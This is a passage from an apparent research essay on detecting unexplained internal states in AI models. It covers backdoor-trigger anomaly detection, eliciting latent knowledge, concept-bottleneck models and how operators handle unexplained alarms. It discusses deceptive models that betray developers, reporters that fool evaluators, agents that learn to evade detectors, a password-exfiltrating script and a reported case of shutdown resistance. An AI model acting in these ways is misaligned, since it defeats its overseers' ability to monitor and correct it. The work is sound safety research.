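The detector didn't use descriptions of the triggers, so the results are good evidence that detection can work without descriptions. They are weaker evidence that it works for states nobody can describe, because people can describe all of the triggers. All of these methods depend on the trusted set. If an uninterpreted state had been making a model's work slightly worse throughout that set, its influence would look normal. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers need to know what counts as a single mechanism before they can be confident that an unusual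 one is active. Current dictionaries list active features, not the mechanisms in the weights that produce them.

A deceptive model is a particularly difficult case. It might behave well in training because that serves its aims, then betray its developers once betrayal serves those aims better. A single mechanism, choosing whatever helps the aims, might produce both the honest and dishonest answers, whereas ARC hopes that different mechanisms explain them. A detector could then treat the betrayal as normal.

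### When the unusual reason is harmless

The opposite problem is mistaking a good new idea for a trick. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, a clever defence against a real thief would be a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. ARC acknowledges that its method might flag this defence as readily as tampering. Keenan and colleagues saw something similar when they gave photographs of house numbers to a network trained on objects and animals. The photographs formed groups far from all other inputs, including the attacks.

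ARC's proposed fix needs a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. They still agree for that reason after a clever defence, but after tampering they agree because someone falsified both. A detector could therefore check whether the sensors agree for the usual reason, and ignore how the diamond was kept safe. This approach depends on the theory of explanation that ARC doesn't yet have.

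An operator who gets an unexplained alarm can block the plan, inspect the vault and, if the diamond is there, add the case to the trusted set. This makes similar false alarms less likely, but if a trick fools the inspector, the detector will come to treat that trick as normal too. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger, so a few mistakes needn't make the detector useless. ARC suggests shutting down a deceptive model and retraining it on the flagged case. That requires someone to know what the model should have done, which may be unclear if the alarm is unexplained.

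To show that detection works on states no one can describe, researchers could choose a feature that people have repeatedly failed to describe and train a model to misbehave whenever that feature is active. ARC recommends making defenders commit to a detector before attackers choose how to hide a backdoor, and the same rule should apply here. The test should also include harmless inputs that are as unfamiliar as the ones that trigger the misbehaviour. If the detector caught most of the misbehaviour and rarely flagged the harmless inputs, a team would have good reason to use it before anyone could describe the feature.

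### Asking the model what it knows

A different approach leaves the internal states unnamed but gets an answer in human terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that controls the vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the system follows a given plan. Another part searches for the plan whose forecast looks best to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to understand, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera.

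The forecast would look perfect, but to make it, the predictor must somehow have represented the photograph. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts. The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, and to train it on cases simple enough for people to answer correctly.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would answer as follows:

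| Case | Truth | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a locked door stops the thief | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief carries it out in plain view | No | Empty stand | No | No |
| In use: a photograph covers the lens | No | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters get every training case right, so training does not favour the honest one. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistakes.

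A direct translator could use thousands of states that nobody has described, as long as it combined them into a correct yes-or-no answer. That answer would be enough to act on because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, someone who hears that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

Translation is fairly easy when the predictor's concepts correspond to human ones. Suppose the predictor records what is at each position (x, y, z), while people think in terms of "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator can find the diamond's position and look up which of these places contains it. But if the predictor doesn't represent diamonds, and tracks atoms or some summary of its own, the translation is much more complicated to learn. The human simulator's job hardly changes, because it only has to model people.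 A training method that favours simple reporters could therefore favour the dishonest human simulator in just the cases where the model's concepts are least like ours. *ARC's first technical report* calls learning this translation the core difficulty.

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prize competition proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depended more on the predictor's internal state, since a pure human simulator ignores most of it. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would think possible after watching the video. Its answers would depend heavily on the state without translating any of it.

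*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has since proved that no training method that uses only feedback on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest agent and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict can behave identically throughout training, so the feedback can't separate them. The proof assumes that every question refers to a variable with a name that both sides understand, so the difficulty arises even without unfamiliar concepts. It doesn't show that an honest agent is unlikely or rule out methods that examine the agent's internals.

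One recent attempt, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model how good the oversight is. After training, the model is supposed to act as though an ideal evaluator were checking its work. This helps only if the model extrapolates to an evaluator who sees the truth, but it might extrapolate to one who is only a little harder to fool than those in training.

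When a reporter warns that the diamond will be gone, the operator can choose another plan, ask whether the camera will still be working, or run a small trial and send someone to check the result. Without an explanation, though, the operator doesn't know which weakness in the vault to repair. A bare "no" is also hard to trust over a clear picture of the diamond, especially if earlier warnings were wrong. A reporter that only answers questions also won't reveal a harm that nobody thought to ask about.

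Chess would be a good test of whether a reporter can translate unglossed states, because deep analysis can often establish who is winning. Researchers could train a reporter for a strong program only on positions that grandmasters judge correctly, then test it on positions they misjudge. A human simulator would repeat the grandmasters' errors. Suppose the reporter got these positions right, but removing an unglossed direction from the program made the reporter fail on them and not on others. Then it had probably been translating something that people couldn't describe.

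### Building a model around named concepts

Developers might avoid much of this by making a model readable from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a model called Steerling-8B this way at the company Guide Labs. They extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens of text. Between the main network and the final step that scores each possible token, they inserted a module that divides the result into parts:

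token score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels, and the residual contains whatever the named and unnamed concepts don't capture. Because the parts add up exactly, researchers can calculate how much each named concept contributed to a particular token. They can also strengthen or suppress a named concept directly.

The measured performance loss is modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In a separate series of smaller models, the constraints caused a small loss in efficiency that stayed constant with scale. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how models are designed, and report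 interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones.

Madsen and colleagues found that larger models sent more of their predictions through concepts and less through the residual, but this doesn't show how much the named concepts carry, because there is also an unnamed channel. The sum also describes only the final step. The module contains 4% of the model's parameters, and the main network that precedes it can compute in any way. That network could plan sabotage in a form nobody can read, then activate readable concepts such as "database" and "delete" as it writes the code.

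Barbiero and colleagues set a stricter standard, defining interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model must use each concept as the user does, base its output only on those concepts, and combine them in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions. If a model fully met this standard, the legibility definition would leave out little that affected its output. But the model would meet it because of how its developers built it, and that wouldn't tell us anything about the beliefs or goals of an ordinary model.

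For monitoring, knowing exactly how much each part contributes to a score may be more useful than knowing the concepts' names. Suppose a token's score is 8, of which named concepts supply 5, unnamed concepts 2 and the residual 1. An operator could raise an alarm whenever the unnamed concepts and the residual supply an unusually large share, then switch them off and see whether the model still chooses the same action. If the action changes, the operator knows that those parts mattered but still can't explain why.

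A good test would train such a model to misbehave in response to a pattern missing from its library of 33,000 concepts. If the unnamed share rose reliably before the misbehaviour, and suppressing it stopped the misbehaviour without much other damage, the design could monitor at least some unnamed states. If the unnamed share looked normal, the harmful computation would probably be happening earlier in the network.

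### What to do when nobody can explain the alarm

If a detector flags an internal state that nobody can interpret just as a coding agent is about to install a backup script, the operator can hold the script and restart copies of the agent from the same point. Some copies should have the state set to its usual value, and others should get random changes of the same size, as in the tests for identifying a representation without interpreting it. If the original agent and the randomly changed copies all write a script that sends passwords to an outside server, and the copies with the usual value don't, the operator learns that the state matters and that its effect is dangerous. This only requires comparing the scripts, which any competent programmer can read.

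If the scripts are the same, the operator has learned less, because the state might affect only what the agent does next week, or the agent might have another way of reaching the same result. Running the agent for longer in a sealed copy of the system would help check both possibilities, though the agent might behave differently if it recognised the copy as a test.

Even when the experiment succeeds, the operator can't predict very well where else the problem will appear. Suppressing the state everywhere could disable something useful, and suppressing it only for backup scripts could leave the same danger in payment software. The explanation of Gemini's shutdown resistance pointed to a specific repair, but an unexplained alarm doesn't. If developers retrain the agent until the alarm stops, they may teach it to behave the same way without triggering the detector.

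A customer whose agent stops halfway through a job will want to know what it did wrong, and "its internal state was unusual" gives them nothing to correct or dispute. That may be acceptable for a short pause, but if the operator wants to withdraw the agent permanently, it would be much better to show the customer the two scripts.
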